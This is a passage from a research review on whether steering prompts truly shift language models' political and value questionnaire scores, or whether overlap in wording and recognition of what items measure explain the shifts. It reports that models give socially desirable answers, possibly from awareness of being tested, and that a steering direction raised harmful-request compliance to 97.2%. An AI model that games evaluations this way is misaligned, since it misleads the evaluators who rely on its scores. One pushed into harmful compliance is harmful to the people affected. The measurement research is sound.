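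The labels "left", "right", "libertarian" and "authoritarian" are the names of the PCT's four poles, so the prompt gives the model a position on the test's chart. Comparing the prompt with the propositions word by word would miss this overlap. To answer as prompted, the model only has to know what people in that corner of the chart usually think. Bernardelle and colleagues chose the labels because they are opposites on the chart, and they describe the experiment as a stress test of how far a model can move. They also point out that the PCT is widely available online, so models may have seen its propositions in training.

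A political label can outweigh the rest of the persona. Without a label, the 200,000 results for Llama 3.1 70B were on average 1.45 points from their centre. The left-libertarian label cut this distance to 0.74, so very different personas got similar political results. The right-authoritarian label raised it to 2.28, perhaps because some of the personas fitted the label badly.

A persona can imply an answer to a particular proposition even without an added political label. Bernardelle and colleagues found that personas with a business theme moved to the right and those with a history theme to the left, mainly because of a few propositions, including one about selling drinking water as a commodity. The persona collection includes a community organisation that wants legal help "to challenge water privatization policies". That description doesn't mention a political camp, but the answer to the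 water question is fairly obvious.

### Labels compared with real people

Researchers can test a political label by comparing a model's answers under that label with the answers of people who describe themselves that way. Münker (2024), in *Towards "Differential AI Psychology" and in-context Value-driven Statement Alignment*, had seven models answer the MFQ as someone "politically and ethically" liberal, moderate or conservative, and compared the results with published averages for people of each persuasion. In the sample of anonymous internet users, the liberal label moved six of the seven models closer to liberals, but the conservative label moved five further from conservatives.

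Abdulhai and colleagues had seen the same thing in GPT-3. With no prompt, its five scores differed from those of conservatives in that sample by a total of 1.23 points. After the prompt "You are politically conservative," the difference rose to 2.44. The prompted model gave less weight to fairness, which real conservatives rate highly, and the researchers suspect that it had learned a caricature of conservatism. In the donation task, the conservative prompt lowered the average donation to $24, and the model usually refused to give anything, although the researchers cite evidence that American conservatives give more to charity than liberals do.

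A PCT score can't reveal a caricature in this way, because a caricature of a right-authoritarian scores closer to the corner of the chart than most real ones would. Using the MFQ doesn't solve the problem by itself either. In these two studies, it helped to compare the scores with a human average.

### What counts as a shift

Almost any text placed before the questions can move a PCT score. D'Avenia and Basile (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, gave models the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article and then asked for an opinion on each proposition. The articles covered topics such as everyday objects, musical genres and American presidents. The table gives some of the average shifts for a version of Llama 3.1 8B modified to refuse less often.

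| Opening paragraph about | Economic shift | Social shift |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | +1.19 | +0.33 |
| Sinks | +0.68 | +0.97 |
| Gospel music | +0.58 | +1.46 |
| Barack Obama | −1.58 | −0.57 |
| Donald Trump | +5.25 | +3.01 |

A paragraph about tables, which have nothing to do with taxation, moved the model's Political Compass score by more than a point. For scale, D'Avenia and Basile note that the Political Compass website placed Trump and Biden about one point apart on economics and two on social questions in 2020. One of the model's replies began "As a sink (or basin, for our UK friends)".

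The Trump paragraph moved this model about as far as the right-authoritarian label moved the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B in Bernardelle and colleagues' study. This suggests a name can work as a label, and in these runs the model often imitated the politician. The left-libertarian label moved the ordinary model by 0.74 points on the economic axis, less than the paragraph about tables moved the modified one. The comparison is rough because the two studies collected answers differently. But a shift of around one point on either axis means little without a control in the same setup, ideally an irrelevant text of similar length.

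The control also matters for the direction of the shift, because most of the irrelevant paragraphs pushed the model to the right and towards authoritarianism. Part of the shift measured for a right-wing steering prompt may therefore come from adding any text at all, while a left-wing prompt has to overcome that effect. Rewording the question can also change the score. When Bernardelle and colleagues paraphrased their instructions, the average position moved by 0.1 to 0.5 points on the economic axis and 0.2 to 1.5 on the social axis, depending on the model.

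### Forced choices and open answers

A model that must pick one of the PCT's four answers always ends up with a position. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow* (Röttger et al., 2024) found that models often gave different opinions when they could answer freely, and that small prompt changes altered the answers in both formats. Wright and colleagues, whom D'Avenia and Basile cite, also found a difference between open and closed answers that year.

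Later work has shown that open answers have problems of their own. The shifts caused by tables and sinks all came from open answers, which a second model sorted into the PCT's four options. This second model agreed with a human reader on 91% of a sample of 200. The ordinary Llama model gave no clear opinion in about 35% of its replies, which is why D'Avenia and Basile turned to the modified version. But where the ordinary model did take a position, the modified one got the same label only 68% of the time, so fixing the refusals had also somewhat changed the model's answers.

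Bernardelle and colleagues kept forced-choice questions because their experiments needed more than 260 million responses, too many to collect as open text. The shifts they report are therefore changes in which option a model picks, and the model might argue for something milder in an essay. Bernardelle and colleagues point to IssueBench, a more recent test in which Röttger and colleagues used realistic requests for writing help and found persistent political biases that vary by issue. A pair of coordinates can't represent that variation.

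### One proposition worked through

For the PCT proposition "All authority should be questioned", the label "left-libertarian" implies "strongly agree" and "right-authoritarian" implies "strongly disagree". Neither label shares a word with the proposition, although "authoritarian" is close to "authority".

A retired nurse might want higher taxes on wealth, support legalising cannabis and think patients should do what their doctors tell them. She might well call herself a left-libertarian, but she might still disagree with the proposition because of the word "all". The table compares a prompt that contains only the label with one that lists her three opinions and no label.

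| Answer | Prompt with the label "left-libertarian" | Prompt with the nurse's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | Fits the stereotype, so it can't separate adoption from recognition | The model inferred a political camp and overlooked the doctors |
| Agree | Fits the label, with some caution | Plausible if she trusts doctors but not politicians |
| Disagree | The label had little effect, or the model allowed for exceptions | The model probably used the opinion about doctors |
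| Strongly disagree | The label failed on this proposition | The model stretched one opinion into a general respect for authority |

When a prompt gives a model a political label, the most informative answer is one that departs from the party line, but that answer lowers the model's steering score. Real members of a camp make such exceptions. At Debevc and colleagues' average of 0.47 points per social proposition, someone who answered ten propositions at the opposite extreme from the party line would sit almost five points from the edge of the chart. A model that makes no exceptions would get a better steering score than that person.

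Describing the nurse doesn't fully solve the problem, because her opinion about doctors is also an opinion about authority and so overlaps in meaning with the proposition. Leaving it out removes the overlap, but the prompt then no longer determines the answer. People who favour wealth taxes and legal cannabis disagree about authority, so a model playing one of them could reasonably choose any of the four options. Researchers would need to run many such personas and compare the distribution of answers with a survey of real people who hold the same two opinions.

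## Measuring overlap and its share of a steering effect

The Value Anchor about nature repeats a PVQ-RR item almost word for word, while the label "left-libertarian" shares almost no words with the PCT's propositions. Researchers can measure this difference by counting shared words, comparing meanings, or testing whether a classifier can predict from an item's text which value it measures. It is harder to estimate how much of a steering effect comes from the overlap.

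### Shared words

Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined, so it runs from 0 to 1. Researchers usually leave out common words such as "the" and "to". Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, also trim endings such as "-ing" and the plural "-s", so that "protecting" matches "protect".

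Rozen and colleagues' anchor for power over resources is "having the power that money and possessions can bring", and the closest PVQ-RR item is "to have the power that money can bring". The anchor's content words are power, money, possession and bring. The item has all of these except possession, so the texts share three of four distinct content words and their Jaccard similarity is 0.75.

The similarity depends on how much of the prompt and item is compared. The full prompt begins "Answer as a person that is", which adds two content words, and the full item begins "It is important to her", which adds one. Including both openings gives a similarity of 3/7, or 0.43. Trimming word endings can also change the similarity, which for the nature anchor and its item is 1.0 with trimming and 0.67 without.

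Long prompts cause a bigger distortion. A persona with 60 distinct content words could include all five content words from the nature item and still score only 5/60, or 0.08. It is better to compare the prompt with the items one sentence at a time and report the closest match. Lee and Wang do something similar when they compare two questionnaires, taking the highest similarity between any two items because a single near-duplicate could produce a result that an average would hide.

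Jaccard similarity also misses synonyms. Schwartz's definition of power mentions status, prestige, control and dominance, and one PVQ-40 portrait for power opens with someone who wants "to be in charge and tell others what to do". These two texts have a similarity of 0.

### Closeness in meaning

Sentence embeddings handle synonyms better. They work like the word embeddings that Hyland and colleagues used, but each list of numbers represents a whole text. To calculate the cosine similarity of two lists, researchers treat each list as an arrow, multiply the numbers in matching positions, add up the products, and divide the sum by the lengths of both arrows. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96.

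*Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2014) gives examples from latent semantic analysis, an older technique that represents words by the contexts they appear in. The sentences "doctors operate on patients" and "physicians do surgery" share no words but have a cosine of 0.80. "The radius of spheres" and "the music of spheres" share most of their words but have a cosine of 0.01.

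Embeddings still depend on wording. *Lexical Coupling in GUI Element Grounding* (2026) compares instructions for using software with on-screen labels, and reports rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 between cosine and Jaccard distances across more than 32,000 steps. A low cosine similarity therefore partly reflects low word overlap. The older algorithms that Arnulf and colleagues used also rated "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as very similar. An encoder with the same weakness would give Hyland and colleagues' reverse prompts, which describe someone who does not value power, nearly the same overlap as the ordinary ones.

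Cosines aren't percentages either. *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that a cosine of 0.5 doesn't mean half the meaning is preserved, and the researchers withdrew earlier figures that had converted such scores into percentages.

A cosine similarity is hard to interpret without a reference value. Han, Song and colleagues (2025) provide a useful starting point in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, where they used an OpenAI embedding model to compare questionnaire items with short definitions of the values or traits the items measure.

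| Questionnaire | What it measures | Mean cosine, definition to item |
|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40 | Schwartz's ten values | 0.41 |
| BFI-44 | Big Five personality traits | 0.32 |
| MFQ | Moral foundations | 0.30 |
| SD-3 | Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy | 0.19 |

The definition of power in this comparison comes from Yehudai and colleagues' power prompt, so even a prompt that only defines the value, without trait words or examples, is already similar to the questionnaire. When Han and colleagues asked 21 models to recite the PVQ-40's items from memory, the recited items had an average cosine similarity of 0.37 with the real ones, slightly lower than the definitions did.

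The MFQ's lower figure doesn't mean that it overlaps less with steering prompts. Its definitions come from a website about moral foundations theory, and much of their text is about evolution, which a steering prompt is unlikely to mention. The definition of care refers to "our long evolution as mammals with attachment systems". The prompt that Abdulhai and colleagues kept for care, "You do not like to cause harm", may well be closer to the items than this definition is.

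Researchers can also measure a ceiling for overlap by building a control from the questionnaire items themselves. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They steered four small models towards risk-taking by changing their internal activations, derived most of the changes from short texts, and compared these texts with every item in two questionnaires. On DOSPERT, a questionnaire about risky activities, the control's closest match had a cosine similarity of 0.86, against 0.72 for a set of descriptions of risk-takers. On the BFI-44, a description of a personality profile was almost exactly as close as the control, at 0.717 against 0.718.

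### Sorting items by value

A classifier can measure overlap without a threshold for what counts as a high cosine. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) calculated the similarity between each item and the definition of every value, then checked whether the item was closest to the definition of the value it was meant to measure. With ten values, random guessing would be right one time in ten.

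The classifier was correct for 77% to 81% of the items in the PVQ and Big Five questionnaires, but for only 11% to 26% of a set of replies to real user questions, which human raters had linked to the same values and traits. When Song and colleagues rewrote the PVQ-40's items to make their values less obvious, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 42.5%, still about four times chance.

The same test works on steering prompts if researchers replace the ten definitions with ten prompts, one per value. High accuracy would mean that the prompts' text is enough to sort the items by value. A simple program could then choose "very much like me" for every item closest to the power prompt and leave the other answers unchanged. It would get a large steering effect for power without representing a person.

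### How far wording predicts people's answers

In their semantic theory of survey response, Arnulf and colleagues (2014) proposed that people's answers to different survey items correlate partly because the items mean similar things. Someone who rates "Today is Monday" as very true will probably give "Tomorrow is Tuesday" the same rating, and someone who agrees with "I like to work here" will probably agree with "I do not want to quit this job".

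To test the theory, Arnulf and colleagues scored the similarity of every pair of items in several questionnaires. They used latent semantic analysis, trained on newspapers, business magazines and press releases, and an algorithm based on WordNet. They checked how well these scores predicted the correlations between people's answers. The table shows how much of the variation in the correlations the scores explained, with and without information about which scale each item belongs to.

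| Respondents | Questionnaires | Wording alone | Wording and scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,649 employees of a financial company | Leadership | 79% | 86% |
| 255 employees of a research agency | Leadership, motivation, work outcomes | 53% | 68% |
| 981 employees of the Norwegian armed forces | Leadership, commitment, work outcomes | 47% | 87% |
| 5,332 business students | Personality | 0.4% | – |

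Arnulf and colleagues' summary gives a range of 60% to 86%, which fits the last column better than the column for wording alone. The fuller model also reproduced the average correlations between scales exactly. This isn't evidence for the theory, because a model with a separate constant for each pair of scales will always match those averages.

Some of the 79% also came from knowledge about leadership that the algorithms couldn't have gotten from the items' wording. The algorithms handled negation badly, so Arnulf and colleagues made the similarity scores negative for pairs that combined an item about passive or absent managers with another kind of item. This was reasonable, since theory suggested that these pairs would be negatively correlated, and the rule correctly identified 255 of the 264 negative correlations.

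The personality test is the clearest exception. Arnulf and colleagues had expected this because designers of personality tests sometimes avoid near-synonyms, but the algorithms may also have been too crude. Song and colleagues' newer encoder matched 77% of the items in a different personality questionnaire to the right trait.

Another objection is that related questions should have related answers. People who like their jobs are less likely to leave, so a correlation that an algorithm can predict from the wording may still be a fact about people. Liu (2026), in *What are we really measuring?*, argues that predictability from language doesn't by itself make a scale invalid, and that the problem arises when the scores predict nothing beyond what the wording already implies.

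*Culture Blind Leadership Research*, a later paper on the theory, limits its claim to predicting how people's answers to different items relate to one another, not how high they score. A person still has to decide whether they like where they work, and the meaning of the words then constrains many of their other answers. A steering prompt supplies that first decision too, so wording could account for more of a steered model's answers than of a person's.

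### A regression on single items

To test this, researchers could see whether the items closest to a prompt shift the most. For a power prompt and the 40-item PVQ, a simple regression would be:

shift = *a* + *b* × similarity + *c* × target

Here, shift is the steered score minus the unsteered score for one item, and similarity is the cosine between the item and the prompt. Target is 1 for the three power items and 0 for the other 37. The coefficient *b* measures how much more an item shifts when its wording is closer to the prompt, and *c* is the extra shift for power items after accounting for similarity.

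Because the formula gives each group its own average, the gap between the two groups splits exactly into a part for similarity and a part for *c*. Suppose power items rise 2 points more than the others and their similarity to the prompt is 0.2 higher. Similarity then accounts for 0.8 points, or 40% of the gap, if *b* is 4, and for 1.6 points, or 80%, if *b* is 8. The share therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers can estimate *b*.

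The estimate is likely to be poor because, as the classifier results suggest, few power items are far from a power prompt and few other items are close to it. In practice, *b* comes from comparing the three power items with one another and the 37 other items with one another.

The 37 other items can also bias *b*. Many of those closest to the prompt will be about achievement, a neighbouring value that should rise with power even if wording has no effect, and this makes *b* too high. Scores on universalism items should fall whatever their wording, which could bias *b* in either direction. Random error in the similarity scores tends to pull *b* towards zero, which shifts part of the wording effect into *c*.

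Even a perfect estimate of *c* wouldn't measure consistent adoption, because construct recognition also raises scores on power items, whatever their wording. Adding Jaccard similarity as a predictor wouldn't help much, since it overlaps with cosine similarity. *Semantic algorithms can detect how media language shapes survey responses*, another study in the same line of research on human surveys, raises the question of why similarity measures can distort one another's coefficients when researchers put several into one regression.

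A better approach is to write several prompts for each value. Each item's distance from the prompt then varies while the value it measures stays the same, so researchers can compare the item with itself across prompts.

### What studies of language models have measured

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how similar a value-steering prompt is to each questionnaire item and related that similarity to the size of the steering effect, though a few studies come close.

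In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave two models personas based on 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, including their personal values, and asked them 15 attitude questions. The persona detail closest in meaning to a question tended to influence the answer most. When the researchers removed the most influential detail, the one ranked second became the most influential for 13 of the 15 questions. Deleting an overlapping phrase from a steering prompt may therefore just make the model rely on the next closest one.

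The models also relied too much on the personas. The variation that personas explained in the models' answers equaled 62% of the variation in people's answers for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini. The same information explained only 19% of the variation in people's own answers. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that choosing persona details that correlated with human answers in survey data produced closer matches to those answers than choosing details similar in meaning to the question.

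Lee and Wang's results are more reassuring. They gave models a real person's answers to one questionnaire and had them fill in another. For each of 139 pairs of questionnaires, they compared the correlation between the two sets of scores in models with the same correlation in people. The model and human correlations matched fairly well (*r* = 0.70 to 0.73), and keeping only the pairs with below-median word overlap changed *r* by at most 0.03. But only six of the 139 pairs were near-paraphrases, and Lee and Wang say the check had limited power to detect copying. It also didn't use embeddings, so pairs with low word overlap could still have been close in meaning.

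Kocielnik and colleagues came closest to estimating overlap's share of a steering effect. They identified twelve directions in the models' activations linked to superficial features, such as the format of a rating scale or agreement with the questionnaire's items. After they removed these directions from the steering vectors, the vectors kept 64% to 66% of their effect on questionnaire answers. About a third of the effect depended on those features, but not all of the features were forms of overlap with the items. The researchers note that any superficial features they missed would make the remaining effect look too large.

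They also found that sentence structure can matter. Some descriptions of risk-taking were closer in content to DOSPERT but had more effect on the BFI-44, probably because the steering text began "Act as if you're someone who", much like the BFI-44's "I see myself as someone who", whereas DOSPERT only lists activities. Jaccard and cosine scores for the content alone would not capture this kind of overlap.

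### The crossed design

Researchers don't need to measure similarity precisely if they control which items the prompt reuses. They can divide a value's items into two halves, write prompt A from the first half and prompt B from the second, and score both prompts on both halves. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) has part of this design. Its test has five items that overlap with those used to build its steering vectors and five that don't. The full design also needs a second prompt built from the other items.

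The table gives an invented example, with the average rise in score for each combination.

| | First half of items | Second half of items |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, from the first half | +2.6 | +1.6 |
| Prompt B, from the second half | +1.4 | +2.2 |

When a prompt and the items match, the average rise is (2.6 + 2.2)/2 = 2.4 points. When they don't, it is (1.6 + 1.4)/2 = 1.5 points. Reused wording therefore accounts for 0.9 points, or 37.5% of the 2.4-point rise.

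With prompt A alone, the gap would have been 1.0, but some of it could have arisen because the first half was easier to shift. Using both prompts removes that problem if each rise is the sum of the prompt's strength, how easily that half of the items shifts, and a bonus for reused wording. The matched and unmatched averages each include both prompts and both halves once, so subtracting the unmatched average from the matched one cancels the first two terms and leaves only the bonus.

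The 37.5% is a lower bound on the part of the effect that doesn't come from an adopted value, because the unmatched 1.5 points aren't all adoption. The two halves measure the same value and often restate each other. For example, a prompt based on one of the PVQ-40's hedonism portraits also reveals the answers to the other two. Construct recognition and any general tendency to choose higher answers after a prompt also raise scores on both halves. Consistent adoption could explain at most 62.5% of the matched effect, and possibly none of it.

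The answer scale's upper limit can hide some of the bonus. If the unsteered model averages 3.4 on the first half of the items, a rise of 2.6 takes it to 6, the highest possible score. Prompt A might have raised the matched items further if the scale went higher, so the real bonus could be more than 0.9. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing values with low unsteered scores or by writing weaker prompts.

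A more serious problem arises if the halves cover different parts of the value. Suppose prompt A comes from the power portrait about wealth and prompt B from the two about commanding people. A model that consistently played someone who loves money but dislikes giving orders would score higher on the wealth item under prompt A than under prompt B. That difference would add to the measured effect of reused wording, so 37.5% would no longer be a lower bound. Both halves should therefore cover the same aspects of the value, which is impossible for power in the PVQ-40 because only one portrait is about wealth.

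Longer scales are easier to split into balanced halves. Six items can be split into two groups of three in ten ways, and averaging over all ten makes the result less dependent on any one split. Each MFQ foundation has six items, three in each of two formats, so no split into equal halves balances the formats. The PCT has 43 propositions that affect only its social axis, enough to balance the halves by topic as well.

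## How a model recognises what a questionnaire item measures

A model can score high on a value even when the prompt and the questionnaire item share no words. It has to work out from the prompt which value to favour, recognise which value the item measures, and choose the answer that scores high on it.

Suppose a prompt describes someone who values power, and a questionnaire item reads "It matters to them that their bank balance keeps growing year after year." Counting shared words would show no overlap, but a model that links wealth to power, and the top of the scale to "very much like me", will still pick that answer. Models may not carry out these steps separately or in this order, but researchers have tested each ability separately.

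### Finding the target

When a prompt names the value, a model can easily recognise which items measure it. Models can also infer the target value from indirect hints. For example, Song and colleagues found that giving a model a persona aged 80 or older shifted its PVQ answers in much the same direction as older Europeans' answers differ from everyone else's.

Even without a steering prompt, a model may favour answers that make it look good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) describes this tendency in people as choosing the socially preferred answer over the one that reflects how they behave, and cites studies that found a similar bias in models. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) attributes the models' bias to their awareness, possibly only implicit, that they are taking a test. The unsteered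 score is therefore not a neutral baseline. If a model's default answers favour benevolence over power, part of a power prompt's effect comes from cancelling that default.

### Matching items to values

Han and colleagues tested 21 models on items from four questionnaires: the PVQ-40, the MFQ, the BFI-44 and the SD-3. They gave each model one item at a time, with the questionnaire's name and a list of what it measures, and asked which value or trait the item belonged to. The models' average F1 score was 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Guessing would score about 0.1 on the PVQ-40.

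F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Suppose a model labels all three power portraits in the PVQ-40 as power, but also labels the four achievement portraits as power. Its recall is 1 because it finds every power item, and its precision is 3/7 because only three of its seven choices are right. Its F1 is therefore 0.6.

Song and colleagues used a harder version of the test. They paired each item with every value or trait and asked seven models, yes or no, whether the item measured it. A "yes" to a neighbouring value counted as a mistake.

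| Material | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| PVQ-40 | 0.69 |
| PVQ-21 | 0.72 |
| BFI-44 | 0.83 |
| BFI-10 (a short version of the BFI) | 0.80 |
| Realistic questions with replies | 0.09 |

On the PVQ-40, no model scored above 0.60 for power, while four of the seven got a perfect score for achievement. The yes-or-no format may explain much of the difference from Han and colleagues' result, because a model that has to choose one value can pick the best fit. These scores also suggest that a power prompt could raise achievement scores because the model mistakes achievement items for power items. Schwartz's circle predicts the same rise without any such mistake.

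The realistic material comes from Value Portrait, a dataset of real questions from chatbot users and advice columns, each with several possible replies. In one question, someone is unsure whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. The larger models recognised the values in this material no better than the smaller ones.

The score of 0.09 needs careful interpretation because the labels in Value Portrait don't come from reading the replies. Value Portrait asked 681 people how similar each reply was to their own thinking, and linked a reply to a value if people who scored high on that value tended to identify with the reply. Human readers might also struggle to name the value from the text, and Song and colleagues had no comparable data from people. The result shows that it is far easier to recognise what a questionnaire item measures than which value is linked to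 one of these replies, but it doesn't show that models miss values in conversation.

### Choosing the answer

To test the last step, Han and colleagues gave models an item, the value it measures and the answer options, and asked them to pick the option that would produce a target score, either the lowest, middle or highest on the scale. The models missed the target by an average of 0.45 points, compared with 1.73 points for random answers on a five-point scale and 2.17 on a six-point scale. GPT-5 missed by 0.10.

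The researchers also tested whether models had memorised the questionnaires. They asked each model to recite an item given only its number, to fill in an item's most informative word, which they had hidden, and to say how many points each answer option earns, including on reverse-scored items. The table shows averages over the four questionnaires for a few of the models.

| Model | Recited items (cosine with real text) | Hidden word found | Items matched (F1) | Error in scoring options | Error in hitting target |
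|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 79% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.46 | 64% | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.20 | 29% | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.16 | 33% | 0.88 | 2.29 | 0.60 |
| Average of 21 models | 0.31 | 39% | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The evidence for memorisation is mixed. Across all four questionnaires, as on the PVQ-40, the recited items were on average no closer to the real ones than short definitions were. GPT-5's recited items were much closer. Some of the recital scores are based on very few answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 on the MFQ, but it refused 97% of the requests, and Han and colleagues excluded refusals from the scores.

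Models found the hidden word in 57% of PVQ-40 items, against 31% to 35% for the other questionnaires. But PVQ-40 portraits have two sentences, and the second often restates the first. If the hidden word were "rich", a reader who had never seen the questionnaire could guess it from "a lot of money and expensive things". Han and colleagues acknowledge that they had no uncontaminated model for comparison.

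### What contamination means for steering

Han and colleagues call a model contaminated if it has learned a questionnaire's items or scoring from its training data. They found stronger signs of this for the PVQ-40 and BFI-44 than for the MFQ and SD-3, and suggest that the first two are more widely available online.

These results make a high PVQ score weak evidence that steering worked, because a model that can produce any score on request can also produce the one a steering prompt implies. But the target-score test named the value and explicitly asked for a number, so it shows only that models can do this. A steered model might arrive at the same answers some other way.

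The results also don't show that the ability comes from memory. On the PVQ-40, Qwen3 14B hit its targets with no measurable error, yet the items it recited had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 with the real ones, less than half the figure for Schwartz's definitions. The item and the options gave the model enough information to choose an answer without remembering the questionnaire. Replacing the PVQ with an unpublished questionnaire would therefore prevent recall but leave recognition largely intact.

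### Hiding what items measure

To test the role of recognition, Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items of the PVQ-40 and BFI-44 to make the values and traits they measure less obvious. Half of one rewritten power item is a sentence about a bank balance. For conformity, the portrait about following rules became one about stopping at a red light at an empty intersection at 3 a.m. The BFI-44's "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

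They then measured how consistently models answered items for the same value, using a statistic called eta-squared (η²). It is the share of the variation in item scores that remains after replacing each score with the average for its value:

η² = (variation between the values' averages) / (total variation between items)

Suppose two power items score 6 and 4, and two benevolence items score 3 and 1. The averages are 5 and 2, and the overall average is 3.5. Both averages are 1.5 away from the overall average, so the variation between values across the four items is 4 × 1.5² = 9. The total variation uses each score's distance from the overall average, and is 2.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 2.5² = 13. η² is 9/13, or 0.69.

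Even random labels give an expected η² of 0.23 for the PVQ-40 and 0.09 for the BFI-44, because small groups differ by chance. The table shows average results for eight models without any steering prompt.

| | PVQ-40, original | PVQ-40, rewritten | BFI-44, original | BFI-44, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items an embedding model sorted correctly | 77.5% | 42.5% | 77.3% | 47.7% |
| Language models' recognition (F1) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
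| η² | 0.526 | 0.432 | 0.492 | 0.241 |

The result is strong for personality. η² fell in all eight models (p = 0.004), and its average margin over random labels shrank by about 63%. The evidence is weak for Schwartz's values. η² fell in five models and rose in three, the average margin shrank by about a third, and the drop wasn't significant at the 5% level (p = 0.078).

The PVQ result may be weak because the rewriting did little to hide the values from the language models. It lowered their recognition score by only 0.07, though it nearly halved the embedding model's accuracy. Some rewritten items are still easy to classify. The one for religious tradition, for example, mentions weekly services, fasts and prayer. Song and colleagues wrote these sentences for the experiment, so the models couldn't have memorised them and must recognise the values by understanding the text.

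η² may also fall because the rewritten items measure a value less well. "Stops at a red light at 3 a.m." may be a less reliable sign of conformity than "follows rules", because people stop at red lights for other reasons. If so, people's answers would also become less consistent. Song and colleagues checked the rewritten items with an embedding model and language models, but they don't report giving them to people.

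Rewriting the items brought the questionnaire results closer to those of Value Portrait, a more realistic test. Song and colleagues ranked the values by the probability each model assigned to the Value Portrait replies linked to them. The average rank correlation between this ranking and the PVQ-40 scores rose from 0.31 with the original items to 0.42 with the rewritten ones. For personality, it rose from 0.26 to 0.46. This suggests that obvious items were distorting the scores, though the agreement was still modest.

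### The effect of instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is the later stage of training that turns a text-continuing model into one that follows requests. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after this stage. They couldn't rely on the untuned models to give usable answers, so they used the probability each model gave to each numbered option.

On the original PVQ-40, η² rose after tuning in all four models, from an average of 0.417 to 0.613. On the rewritten items, the average barely changed, from 0.453 to 0.447. The simplest reading is that tuning makes models answer items measuring the same value more consistently when that value is easy to recognise.

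The gain was smaller on the rewritten items in all four pairs, but with only four pairs, the lowest possible p-value was 0.0625. The results also varied a lot. In the smallest Gemma model, η² rose from 0.194 to 0.523 on the original items and from 0.457 to 0.546 on the rewritten ones. Personality scores showed no consistent pattern.

After tuning, questionnaire scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points, which fits the idea of socially desirable answers. On the Value Portrait replies, the corresponding measure rose in seven comparisons and fell in five, with an average change of zero. Tuning changed the probabilities of the replies in a broadly similar way across models, but those changes did not match the changes in questionnaire scores.

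### What prompts change inside a model

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared how models internally represent values that a prompt asks for and values that appear without one. They collected 26,334 real messages to chatbots and had models reply with and without a prompt such as "You value Stimulation", followed by a definition. Another model sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value. For each condition, the researchers subtracted the average activations for replies that didn't express the value from the average for replies that did.

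This gave two directions for each value, one prompted and one unprompted. Adding either direction to a model's activations steered it without any prompt text. The two directions overlapped, so the researchers also removed from each the part it shared with the other. The table shows Qwen2.5 7B's average gains on the English PVQ when it chose an option and when it wrote its own answer, which GPT-4o scored.

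| Direction added | Chosen option (1 to 6) | Free text (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.86 | +1.03 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.12 |
| Unprompted, overlap removed | +0.23 | +0.57 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.31 | +0.52 |

The part found only in the prompted direction helped much more than its unprompted counterpart when the model chose an option, but not when it wrote freely. Much of what a prompt adds may therefore help a model answer questionnaires. The result was less clear for Llama 3.1 8B, where the prompted part kept a small lead in free text. The researchers chose the layer and steering strength partly from PVQ scores, so the gains in the table are probably overstated.

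Shared wording can't explain all of the gains. Han, Lim and colleagues took the directions from English replies and tested them on translations of the PVQ. In Qwen2.5 7B, the prompted direction raised scores on the Korean version by 1.95 points. The effect was much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, and the Korean scores fell in a smaller Qwen model.

The unprompted directions favoured a wider range of words, while the prompted ones concentrated on a value's standard terms, such as "success" for achievement. An automated analysis of individual neurons found a similar difference. Neurons specific to unprompted achievement responded to text about personal projects, effort and setbacks, while those specific to prompted security responded to words such as "warning" and "threat". But the analysis found a recognisable value-related meaning in only 5% to 9% of the neurons it selected, so these examples may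 not be typical.

Part of the prompted effect isn't specific to any value. When the researchers subtracted the unprompted direction from the prompted one for each of the ten values, the differences pointed in similar directions. Adding their average made models more obedient in general. With system prompts that encouraged compliance, the share of harmful requests that succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B on one benchmark rose from 13.3% to 97.2%. A steering prompt may therefore raise a PVQ score partly by making the model more willing to do what the prompt asks.

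The prompted directions also worked outside the PVQ. The researchers tested them on 2,973 dilemmas that GPT-4o had written without naming the value at stake. In one, a team leader must decide whether to ask a struggling colleague to work extra hours before a deadline. A second model compared the steered and unsteered replies and chose the one that expressed the value more strongly. Both kinds of direction steered the replies towards the target value, and the prompted kind was slightly stronger across all the study's tests.

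It is hard to say whether the steering prompts worked as well on dilemmas as on the PVQ, because a win means only that one reply expressed the value more strongly and can't be converted into points on a questionnaire. In the deadline example, the unsteered model already suggested flexible hours and a lighter workload, while the model steered towards benevolence explicitly advised against asking for overtime. That could count as a win even though the advice hardly changed.

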